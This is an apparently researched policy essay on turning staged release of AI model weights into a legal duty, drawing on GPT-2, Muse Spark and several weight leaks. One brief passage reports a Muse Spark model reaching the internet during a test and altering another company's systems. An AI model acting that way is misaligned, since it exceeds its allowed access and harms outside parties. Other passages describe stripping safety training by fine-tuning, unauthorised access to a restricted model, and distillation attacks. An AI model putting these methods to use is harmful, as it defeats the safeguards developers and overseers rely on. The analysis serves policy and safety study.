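# Turning voluntary staged release of AI models into a legal obligation

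## What staged release is and what a legal duty would add

Staged release is the practice of widening access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model in steps, with a decision before each step. A developer might first let people use the model through a service it runs, then let selected researchers examine it more closely, and only later, if at all, post the model itself for anyone to download. OpenAI made the practice famous in 2019, when it held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for several months. OpenAI did this voluntarily, but a law could make the steps compulsory. A rule about the order of steps only makes sense if some are harder to reverse than others, so this section starts with what a developer gives up at each one.

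In a staged release, the developer holds back or hands over the model's weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the state's law on the most powerful models, defines weights in nearly the same way. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help, and can fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behaviour.

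An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The popular name, "open source", is imprecise because most developers who publish weights keep their training code and data private, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Vagle (2026) explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that the leading American laboratories have traditionally kept the weights private too and sold access to models on their own servers.

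### What the developer keeps at each step

With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests through an app or, from their own software, through an application programming interface (API). Because every request reaches those servers, the developer can log it, filter it and cut off a customer who abuses the service. But even API providers see little of what their customers build, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide that the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI.

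Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private version that the customer can use without receiving the weights. The developer can still cut off access, but the safeguards now depend partly on the customer's data. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning services can override a hosted model's safety training, and that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken it unintentionally. A law that treated all hosted models as safe would not address this risk.

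Researcher access gives vetted people more than the public gets, such as the weights, the model's internal states, or a version without the usual refusals. They may work inside an environment that the developer controls or download the weights under an agreement not to share them, though such an agreement is a much weaker safeguard. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls gated downloads unreliable as a technical mechanism because recipients can share a screen, a password or the weights themselves, though the gate is still some barrier.

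| Step | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Requests, answers and accounts | The model, its filters and usage limits, for everyone at once | Any account, or the whole service |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, plus the examples customers upload | The same, plus rules on which examples to accept | Any customised version |
| Researcher access in a controlled environment | Who is working on the model and what they run | Tools and permissions | Access, at any time |
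| Researcher access by restricted download | Who received the weights | Only later versions | The legal permission, though not the copy |
| Open weights | Public copies and whatever people report | Only later versions | Nothing already downloaded |

### A gradient of options and a sequence in time

Solaiman, who works at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, arranged options like these in six levels, from fully closed systems through gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable weights to fully open systems, whose data and code are also public. More open systems allow more outside auditing and research but leave the developer with less control. Solaiman placed systems from 2018 to 2022 according to how their developers first released them, so GPT-2 is listed under "Gradual/Staged", although by 2023 anyone could download it.

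The other five levels of the gradient describe who can access what on a given day, while staged release describes how that access changes over time. Two models can both be available through an API, and so be at the same level, even though one developer plans to publish the weights in ninety days and the other never will. A statute on staged release therefore has to regulate how a model moves from one level to another.

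Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Tse and colleagues, who rely partly on the developer's own account. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then broadened access and offered an API, and it published the weights once it had completed its safety evaluations. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 at once and published the weights eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). That was a staged release, rather than a launch schedule, only if Moonshot could have decided during those eleven days to withhold the weights.

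Writers on the subject also differ about what triggers the next stage. Solaiman describes stages that unfold over "a predetermined amount of time". In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who draft safety standards, the developer publishes the weights after a closed period only if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. A developer acting voluntarily can leave the trigger vague, but a statute has to specify whether the developer may proceed once the period ends or must first meet another test.

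Gipiškis and colleagues list a separate measure, in which the developer opens its hosted service gradually, first to a small group of business customers and then to a wider customer base. Legislators could require this too, and it would not involve the model's weights.

### Why publishing weights is the step nobody can undo

At every stage before the weights can be downloaded, they stay on machines the developer controls, so the developer can change the model for everyone or switch it off if something goes wrong. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls available to a host, including monitoring, rate limits, updated safeguards and discontinuing the model, and notes that the host loses all of them over any downloaded copy. Taking down the download page doesn't stop people who already have the file from copying, altering or sharing it, and a safety fix reaches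 only those who choose to install it.

One protection that does stay with the weights is the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo it. Methods that try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have held up little better. Researchers have broken leading ones by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

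A model's size offers some protection. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes making a model available from making it accessible, and estimates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight high-end processors costing about $200,000, even at reduced precision. Most people who could download that model could not run it. But this protection is weaker than it looks, because people with the hardware can do the difficult work for everyone else. Tse and colleagues observe that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and re-release an unsafe derivative for ordinary users.

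*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of open-weight models: broader access, more room for customisation, the ability to run the model locally, and the developer's inability to withdraw the model or to monitor its use. All five, the benefits as well as the loss of control, arise because the user no longer needs the developer. This lets a hospital keep patient records on its own machines, but it also means that nobody can cut off a criminal's access to the model.

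A developer who publishes a model's weights too soon cannot take them back, while one who waits too long loses only that time and can still publish. This is a good reason to make publication the last stage, but a weaker reason never to publish. The argument is also weaker when comparable weights are already online, because withholding another model does little to restrict a capability that anyone can get. Theft of the weights has the same effect as publishing them, so a staged release is only as good as the security during its earlier stages.

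### What a statute would have to contain

The main argument for a legal duty is that voluntary restraint binds only developers who choose it. Gipiškis and colleagues note that a single developer who releases an equally capable model without restrictions gives malicious users a substitute for everyone else's restricted one. The main argument against a duty is that it delays the benefits of openness. Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations set out those benefits in a 2026 letter, which Slater (2026) summarises in *Supporting Openness & Safety* as wider access, stronger competition, more control for users and better security.

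A legislature that accepted the case for a duty would have six things to settle.

- Covered models. California's law counts computing power: it reaches models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year. Operations are easier to count than dangers. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI means general-purpose AI) asks for risk tiers that rest on what a model can do, which is closer to the point but requires somebody to test the model first.
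- Stages. Here existing definitions help little. To "deploy" a model in California is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so opening an API and publishing the weights are the same legal act. Handing a model to someone mainly to evaluate it does not count as deployment at all. A staging statute would have to pull these apart.
- An advancement test, meaning the evidence that moves a model to the next step. Tse and colleagues offer one for the last step: publish fully only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that somebody has uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned.
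- A decision maker. It could be the developer, a regulator or an outside evaluator. Under the European Code the developer decides.
- A deadline or a default. Somebody has to bear the cost of an unanswered application. If silence counts as approval, an understaffed agency will wave models through, and if silence counts as refusal, the agency can delay a release forever without giving a reason.
- A penalty. California relies on civil penalties, which its attorney general enforces. A fine can punish a developer for publishing weights too early, but it can't bring them back, so the penalty has to deter in advance or come with a power to stop publication. That power raises constitutional problems of its own.

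### How a staging duty differs from a licence, a notice duty and a ban

A notice duty requires a developer to report a release but not to get approval for it. California's law imposes this kind of duty. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when deploying it, and the largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The duty applies only to new or substantially modified models, so on a plain reading, a developer that hosted a model in January and published the same weights in March might not have to publish a second report.

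A licence is permission to release a model at all. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. A ban forbids release, sometimes only under certain conditions. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to an analysis for the state Assembly.

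A staging duty in its pure form lets the developer start without asking anyone and governs only how access widens afterwards. Drafting choices can soon turn it into something else. If a regulator decides whether the developer may take the final step, the duty becomes a licensing requirement for open weights. If the developer decides and only has to file its reasons, the duty is little more than a notice requirement. If the test for advancing is one that no current model can pass, such as having safeguards that survive any fine-tuning, the statute in effect bans open weights. Two bills with the same title could therefore do opposite things, so the first clauses to read are those that set the decision maker, the test and the default.

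A voluntary arrangement can also become close to mandatory in practice. In August 2026, Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that federal testing before release was voluntary, but that industry executives thought it risky to skip. By October, Conner (2026) was describing the American arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

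### Whether any law already requires staging

As of 5 December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union specifically requires developers to release AI models in stages. CSIS compared nine frameworks up to June 2026, six of them American state bills, and found four duties common to all, none of which is staging: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three enacted state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois statute, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also oblige large developers to protect their weights against theft, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. That duty would help secure a model while its weights are closed,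 but it would not require developers to keep them closed at any stage. The voluntary federal testing exempts American open-weight models, although publishing the weights is the one release step that nobody can reverse.

The European Code comes closest to a legal duty. Its examples of safety measures include staging access to a model, which can mean "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". Developers don't have to use that measure or sign the Code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. But developers who sign promise to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, so a signatory that judged hosted access acceptable and open weights unacceptable would have to hold the weights back. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has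 also been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models, up to ordering a recall. A recall can be effective against a hosted model, but it cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

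## What GPT-2 and later voluntary staging showed

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and the model could continue a short prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured in parameters, or weights: 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion. (OpenAI miscounted at first, so older accounts call the two smallest 117M and 345M.) In February OpenAI published only the smallest.

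OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared from the larger versions of GPT-2: misleading news, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called its decision to withhold them an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations could publish one at first and to give the field more time to discuss what to do.

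OpenAI at first declined to publish the full GPT-2 model and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but it had no sequence of releases yet. It switched to what it called a "staged release" only in May, as MIT Technology Review later noted.

GPT-2's release stages also differ from the ones a staging law would probably use. OpenAI mostly moved from smaller models to larger ones, rather than from hosted access to open weights. Each stage put another set of weights online permanently, and OpenAI used what it learned from the smaller models to judge the larger ones. OpenAI did widen access to the 1.5-billion-parameter model in stages, keeping it private in February, sharing it with selected researchers from May, and publishing the weights in November.

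### Who studied the model between steps

By August OpenAI had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed generated news. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) looked at how extremists might use the model, and the University of Oregon examined its biases. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether statistical methods could still spot the model's text after fine-tuning.

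*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which OpenAI published in August and updated in November, gives the fullest account. It summarizes the contract for research partners, who had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript to it 30 days before sending it to a publisher. They also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was narrow. These terms may suit a voluntary experiment but would be a poor basis for a legal test of whether a release can advance to the next stage, because the developer picks the researchers and can hold back their results.

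### What they measured

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran the reader surveys. In an early survey, GPT-2 continued a real New York Times article, and a person picked the three or four most readable of every 20 attempts. Readers found the picks from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. They found those from the two larger models credible around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article.

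A second survey used stories that no person had selected. A program cleaned up 300 stories from each of the three larger models, and 200 people per model each read one and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. The gap between the last two was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents, and the largest model produced more of the top-rated stories. No reader indicated that they thought a machine had written the text, although one objected that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. The models wrote every story from the first sentence of the same article about a North Korean cargo ship, so the survey supports only limited conclusions about fake news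 in general.

Detection got harder as the models grew. A simple classifier was 88% accurate on the smallest model's text and 74% accurate on the largest's, in a test where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI then built a better detector by fine-tuning a separate language model, RoBERTa, and reached about 95% on the largest. Half the texts in the test were machine-written, so the detector would be less useful where such text is rarer. If only one article in a hundred were machine-written, and the detector erred equally often in both directions, about five of every six articles it flagged would be written by people. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

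OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. By November it still had not seen anyone write code for an attack. This method works for detecting amateurs, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it could miss state-backed groups, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

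CTEC tested what an extremist could do with GPT-2. Its researchers fine-tuned the model on four sets of texts, including the manifestos of white-supremacist killers and the speeches of the Islamic State's leader, and generated about 50 passages from each version. Most of the output kept to the ideology and vocabulary of its source. An existing detector did much worse on these passages than on ordinary GPT-2 text. But it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few flagged passages could give an investigator reasonable suspicion.

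### Whether any finding could have stopped the sequence

OpenAI gave reasons for each step, and its own publications also contain the evidence against.

| Step | What OpenAI cited for going ahead | What pointed the other way |
|---|---|---|
| May, 355 million | Much lower risk than the full model; many groups could already train something similar; demand for beneficial uses | Higher risk of misuse than the smallest model |
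| August, 774 million | Minimal evidence of misuse; beneficial uses of the smaller models; early work with partners | In one group, 72% of readers judged generated articles credible, against 83% for real ones; detectors fell short |
| November, 1.5 billion | Little gain in credibility over the 774-million model; no strong evidence of misuse; help for detection research | CTEC's synthetic propaganda; a detector too inaccurate to work alone |

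In August OpenAI said it planned to publish the largest model within a few months, but that a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774-million model could plausibly change this. It never specified which finding would be enough to stop the release, and the results in the right-hand column were not. OpenAI wrote that the August credibility results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", but it released a model in the same post. In November it said the credibility scores made it "more inclined" to release the largest model, because that model had scored only slightly higher than the one before. Because OpenAI had not set a threshold in advance, it could interpret almost any result as consistent with the decision it was already planning.

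The choice of baseline also helped. Kreps and McCain found the biggest jump in credibility between the 355-million and 774-million models, but their survey dates from October, two months after OpenAI published the 774-million weights. OpenAI then compared the last model with the 774-million model and found a small difference. The comparison was fair, since nobody could withdraw the 774-million model, but OpenAI had created that baseline itself. A developer that compares each release only with its own previous one can greatly increase capability over several releases without any single step looking large. A statutory test would need a rule about which models count as the baseline.

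By November there was little reason left to wait, because other groups had released larger models since August. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process", so the last part of the delay was more a demonstration than a precaution. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they had found it difficult to weigh harms and benefits before publication, and they called for better frameworks for such decisions.

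### Copies and critics

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet published a model of the largest size. Some developers also copied OpenAI's caution. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their fake-news generator, GROVER, in steps, and Hugging Face held back some of its own models.

In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Connor Leahy (2019), an undergraduate in Munich, promised to publish a full-size copy of GPT-2 on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. After discussions with researchers, he kept it private. He conceded in an *Addendum* that his copy was weaker than the original, but he thought others could use it as a shortcut to a better one.

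Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, chose instead to publish the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version in August, soon after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided, and noted that neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted GROVER's code and rebuilt the training data by following links from Reddit, since OpenAI had not published its own. Their model scored similarly to OpenAI's on most of the standard datasets they tried. Their training dataset was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

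Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that they had just shown it wasn't. This is a good argument against a long delay but a weaker one against a short delay, because nobody had published a full-size copy for six months, and OpenAI had claimed only to be buying some time.

The public argument began as soon as OpenAI announced the model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) appeared the next day on the site of the teaching group fast.ai. It made a case for release but left the final answer open, and it asked for a wider range of experts to take part in such decisions. Others pointed out that society had coped with Photoshop. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to generate, and that people had never relied so much on social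 media for the truth.

GROVER's developers, Rowan Zellers and colleagues, made the most technical objection. Their largest model recognised text from the GROVER family with 92% accuracy, and they concluded that releasing large generators helps defenders. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that release had benefits but replied that it also enables misuse and that defences can fail. Some evidence supported them, since RoBERTa, which doesn't generate text, made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of similar capacity. OpenAI nevertheless cited help with detection as a reason for publishing the last model.

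In 2024, Jack Clark, who had worked at OpenAI during the GPT-2 release, compared the release decision to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison added that training a model of GPT-2's class by then cost around $20. With costs falling that fast, any fixed list of models to hold back would have become outdated quickly.

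### Meta's Muse Spark

More recent developers have usually staged access to a model instead of releasing it size by size. In 2022, Stability AI first hosted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman. Moonshot's staged release of Kimi K3 in 2026 lasted about as long, at 11 days.

Meta released its Muse Spark models in stages over several months. In April 2026 it offered the first version to selected partners through a private API preview and said it hoped to open later versions, Fortune (2026) reported. It released version 1.1 to the public through an API on 9 July. On 5 August it disclosed that the model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, because the outside testing firm, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment, and that the model had altered another company's internal systems.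 MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argued that a plan to publish the next version's weights was no reason to test it less rigorously than the hosted one.

Five days after the disclosure, Meta promised to publish the weights of version 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It released them a little over nine weeks later, on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. Meta mentioned additional safety training and work to make the model run faster on various chips, but did not say whether either had delayed the release.

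Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) justifies the last step, releasing the weights, by stating that the model met the thresholds in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI had no such thresholds in 2019. Meta published some results with the weights and promised a full evaluation report "soon", so outsiders could not check the full evidence before the release became irreversible. OpenAI had also published its final findings along with the weights. A legal duty could fix this problem with little burden on developers by requiring them to publish their evidence some weeks before the weights.

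The hosted period also only partly tested the model that Meta eventually published. The public began using version 1.1 in July, and Muse Spark Open is a later version with further safety training. Monitoring an earlier, related model can reveal problems, as OpenAI hoped with its smaller models, but it can't show how the new one behaves once users fine-tune it. Users can do this at home, since Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers despite its 816 billion parameters.

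Commercial timing could explain much of the sequence just as well as safety. Three days before the weights came out, Meta released a stronger hosted model, Muse Wonder, and acknowledged that the open model was weaker, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026). A company that sells access to its best model and gives away an older one will appear to be staging releases even if it learns nothing in between.

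### Feasibility without a comparison

These cases show that staging is feasible. OpenAI completed its staged release of GPT-2 in nine months without a reported leak. During that time, partners studied the largest model, and people built writing aids, games and programming tools on the smaller ones. Meta moved from a private preview to open weights in about six months.

It is much harder to tell whether staging prevented any harm. OpenAI saw little misuse of GPT-2, but perhaps the delay discouraged it, perhaps the model was never very useful to criminals, or perhaps the misuse happened where OpenAI couldn't see it. The closest comparison is the Brown students' release. From August anybody could download their full-size model, and in November OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests that GPT-2 was not very dangerous in 2019, at least in the short run. It is therefore a poor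 test of staging, because there was probably little harm for the delay to prevent. The delay may still have helped by prompting research on detection, though GROVER's developers were also working on that.

OpenAI and Meta staged their releases voluntarily, set their own schedules and judged their own evidence. Neither had to wait for a regulator's decision or give up a release it badly wanted. A law would matter most for developers who would rather publish at once. The closest example among these cases is a pair of students with $50,000 worth of donated computing.

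## Researcher-only access and the record of leaks

Researcher access lets outsiders study a model closely before the developer publishes the weights, the one step it can't undo. Its main weakness is that developers have often provided it by handing over the weights, so any recipient can end the stage by leaking them. OpenAI shared the full GPT-2 with a few partners for six months without a reported leak. In 2023, Meta gave many more people similar access to a model, and its weights were public in about a week.

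### Meta's gate for LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta promised access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people affiliated with government or civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. Approved applicants could download the weights under a licence for noncommercial research. People applied through a Google Form, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks*. In June, two US senators were still asking Meta how it had vetted applicants and how many it had approved.

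On 2 or 3 March (accounts differ), someone posted LLaMA's weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent. Torrents let everyone who downloads a file pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to remove. An engineer who had both versions confirmed that the leaked files matched Meta's own, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Someone proposed adding the torrent link to LLaMA's official GitHub page, beside the application form, to save Meta bandwidth. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so the restriction on access failed before most such work could have finished.

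Meta never quite confirmed the leak. In *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*, Nellis reported for Reuters that the company said "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it would keep sharing models with approved researchers. Meta also tried to have copies removed. VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described early takedown requests, and the head of Hugging Face warned users not to upload the weights. In a copyright notice of 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in llama-dl's network of copies.

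Takedowns like these make a leaked model harder to find and warn companies that they have no licence to use it. But GitHub could remove only what was on its own site, and the torrents kept working. Copyright was also an uncertain basis for the notice, because courts had not settled whether it protects model weights, which are numbers produced by training. A staging statute could give regulators clearer power to order hosting sites to remove leaked weights, though torrents would remain a problem.

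Some security researchers expected the leak to cause a wave of personalised spam and phishing. The Verge also quoted two sceptics, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had found no documented cases of the malicious use that people had been predicting for language models. Three months later, in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) mentioned people using LLaMA to automate their Tinder conversations, but said only that its use for fraud and cybercrime was "easy to imagine". LLaMA was awkward to set up, and few people owned the hardware to run the largest version. The leak is therefore good evidence of how easily weights escape, but, like GPT-2's release, it is poor evidence of how much harm a dangerous model would cause once its weights were public.

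In July 2023 Meta dropped the researcher-only restriction and released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download for free. Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA. Llama 2 drew over 150,000 download requests in its first week, according to Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023). The leak may have contributed to the policy change, but demand alone could explain it, since no company can vet 100,000 people carefully.

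### Stable Diffusion, Mistral and the years since

The Stable Diffusion leak of 2022 more likely came from a researcher with access to the weights than from the hosted service, although Stability AI does not seem to have identified anyone. Solaiman dates the leak to twelve days after the hosted release, but that first stage also let approved researchers download the weights from Hugging Face, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Just over a thousand researchers had received the model by mid-August, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022).

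AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August, records that 4chan users reportedly made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the leaked model. Stability AI released the weights publicly on 22 August (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*). The leak thus gave people who wanted to make such images access only days before the public release. The deepfakes still had real victims, whom neither researcher-only access nor a few more days' delay would have protected.

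A model from the French developer Mistral leaked through a customer. Around 28 January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark of its origin, and was quantised, meaning that Mistral had stored its weights less precisely so that it would run on cheaper hardware. Mensch didn't demand its removal, but suggested on the page that the poster might consider giving credit.

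Mistral's watermark did not stop the leak. Marking each recipient's copy differently may still let a developer trace a leak to its source, and recipients who know this have a reason to be careful. The case also shows that a statute should not limit its security rules to researchers, because a business that tests a model on its own servers before launch can leak the weights just as easily as a university.

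No developer seems to have publicly confirmed a leak or theft of a major model's weights in 2025 or 2026. That is only weak evidence that none happened, since a thief may leave no trace and a victim may prefer to keep quiet. Two kinds of incident in 2026 show how outsiders can get at a model without taking its weights:

- Unauthorised use. Bloomberg reported that a group reached Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model by guessing its online location, with help from information exposed in another company's breach and from one member's access as a contractor. A developer can shut off this kind of access once it finds out.
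- Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of somebody else's. US agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The copy is a different model and may be weaker, but the original developer can't revoke it.

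A law that only protected weights could therefore still let some of a model's abilities spread during the hosted stage.

### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

More recipients make a leak more likely, which is why OpenAI's small restricted release could avoid a leak while larger ones did not. Suppose each recipient independently has the same small chance, p, of leaking the weights in any given month. One recipient gets through a month without a leak with probability 1 − p, so all n recipients get through m months with probability (1 − p)^(nm). The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^(nm).

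Nobody has measured p, the chance that a given recipient leaks a model's weights in a given month, so the figures here are only illustrative. If p is 0.05%, or one in 2,000, the chance of at least one leak over six months is about 6% with 20 recipients and about 45% with 200.

The Stable Diffusion leak suggests that 0.05% may be optimistic. A thousand people held the weights for twelve days, or about 400 recipient-months, so one leak works out to 0.25% per recipient per month. This estimate rests on a single case that people remember because it leaked, so it is probably too high for gated releases in general, but it is useful as a pessimistic alternative.

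| Recipients | Chance of a leak in six months if p is 0.05% | If p is 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 26% |
| 200 | 45% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 95% | Almost certain |

Doubling the length of the research stage raises the risk of a leak as much as doubling the number of recipients, because the formula contains only the product of the two. If a legislature extends the stage to learn more and admits more researchers to be fair, both changes raise the risk.

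Real recipients differ in how likely they are to leak, and their risks are linked. Vetting matters because a few careless people can account for most of the risk. Someone with a 5% monthly chance of leaking adds about as much risk as a hundred people at 0.05%. Colleagues also share passwords and drives, so if a list has 20 names, many more people may have access. On the other hand, 20 people in one well-run laboratory may be safer than 20 strangers. A regulator would do better to count everyone who can reach the files than just the signed agreements.

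### Keeping researchers' work on the developer's machines

The alternative is for researchers to work on the model inside an environment run by the developer or a trusted third party. Health research has moved in this direction. The dbGaP archive at the US National Institutes of Health, which holds genetic and health data, traditionally had a committee approve each project before researchers downloaded the files. UK Biobank, a charity with health data on 500,000 British volunteers, began the same way and then changed its approach.

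According to a report by UK Biobank's oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026), approved researchers could download data from 2012 onwards. The data identified nobody by name, and researchers signed an agreement to delete it when their project ended. UK Biobank added an online platform in 2020, and since mid-2024 nearly all researchers have had to do their analysis there. They could still download their results, but nobody checked whether those files also contained the volunteers' records.

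In April 2026 UK Biobank found its data for sale on a Chinese online marketplace. In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, Murray (2026) said there were three listings, at least one of which appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. UK Biobank traced the data to its platform. In two cases, someone who was not registered on an approved project had used a registered colleague's account. The marketplace removed the listings with the Chinese government's help, apparently before anyone bought the data. UK Biobank banned the institutions involved and closed the platform until it could check everything that researchers take out.

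This breach shows that a "controlled environment" is not always secure, because UK Biobank controlled where researchers worked but not what they took away. Its committee expects manual checks of what researchers take out to be very resource-intensive, and plans an automated system for early 2027. UK Biobank also now has to ask researchers to delete copies they downloaded before 2024, and audit whether they did.

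Model weights should be easier to contain than health records. A large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while a researcher studying it mostly needs to export scores, charts and samples of text. A developer can therefore cap the size of exports and have a person inspect anything unusual. The developer would also need to tie each account to one person, since shared accounts defeated UK Biobank's vetting.

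Controlled environments limit research. The Senate letter, though critical of Meta, acknowledged that having the full model allows kinds of testing that closed systems do not. A controlled environment can support much of this testing if it lets researchers fine-tune the model and inspect its internal states. However, a developer that runs the environment decides which tools researchers may use and could watch what they find. A trusted third party could run it instead, but would need to be at least as secure as the developer because it would also hold a copy of the weights.

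Restricted download makes most sense for models the developer expects to publish soon anyway, because a leak would do little harm. For a model with seriously dangerous capabilities, a controlled environment is worth the expense.

### What the law should do after a leak

After a leak, a statute could keep access restricted, lift the restrictions, or hold the developer responsible. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution gave the best reason for lifting them. He told CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", because most of the public still could not easily get the model but any malicious actor could. Researchers who respect the licence have to wait for a file that criminals already have, which puts defenders at a disadvantage.

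Restricting access to researchers still does some good after a leak. It keeps the model off mainstream hosting sites and out of commercial products, where most people would find it. When a model is as awkward to run as LLaMA, this excludes many casual users. The benefit shrinks as others make the leaked copy easier to run.

Automatically ending a developer's legal duty to restrict access after a leak would also give a developer impatient to publish little reason to guard the weights. Blumenthal and Hawley pointed out that Meta described the spread of LLaMA as a leak while its chief AI scientist called open models key to the company's commercial success. Some users suspected Mistral of leaking its own model, before Mensch blamed the customer's employee. These suspicions are not evidence that either company leaked its model on purpose.

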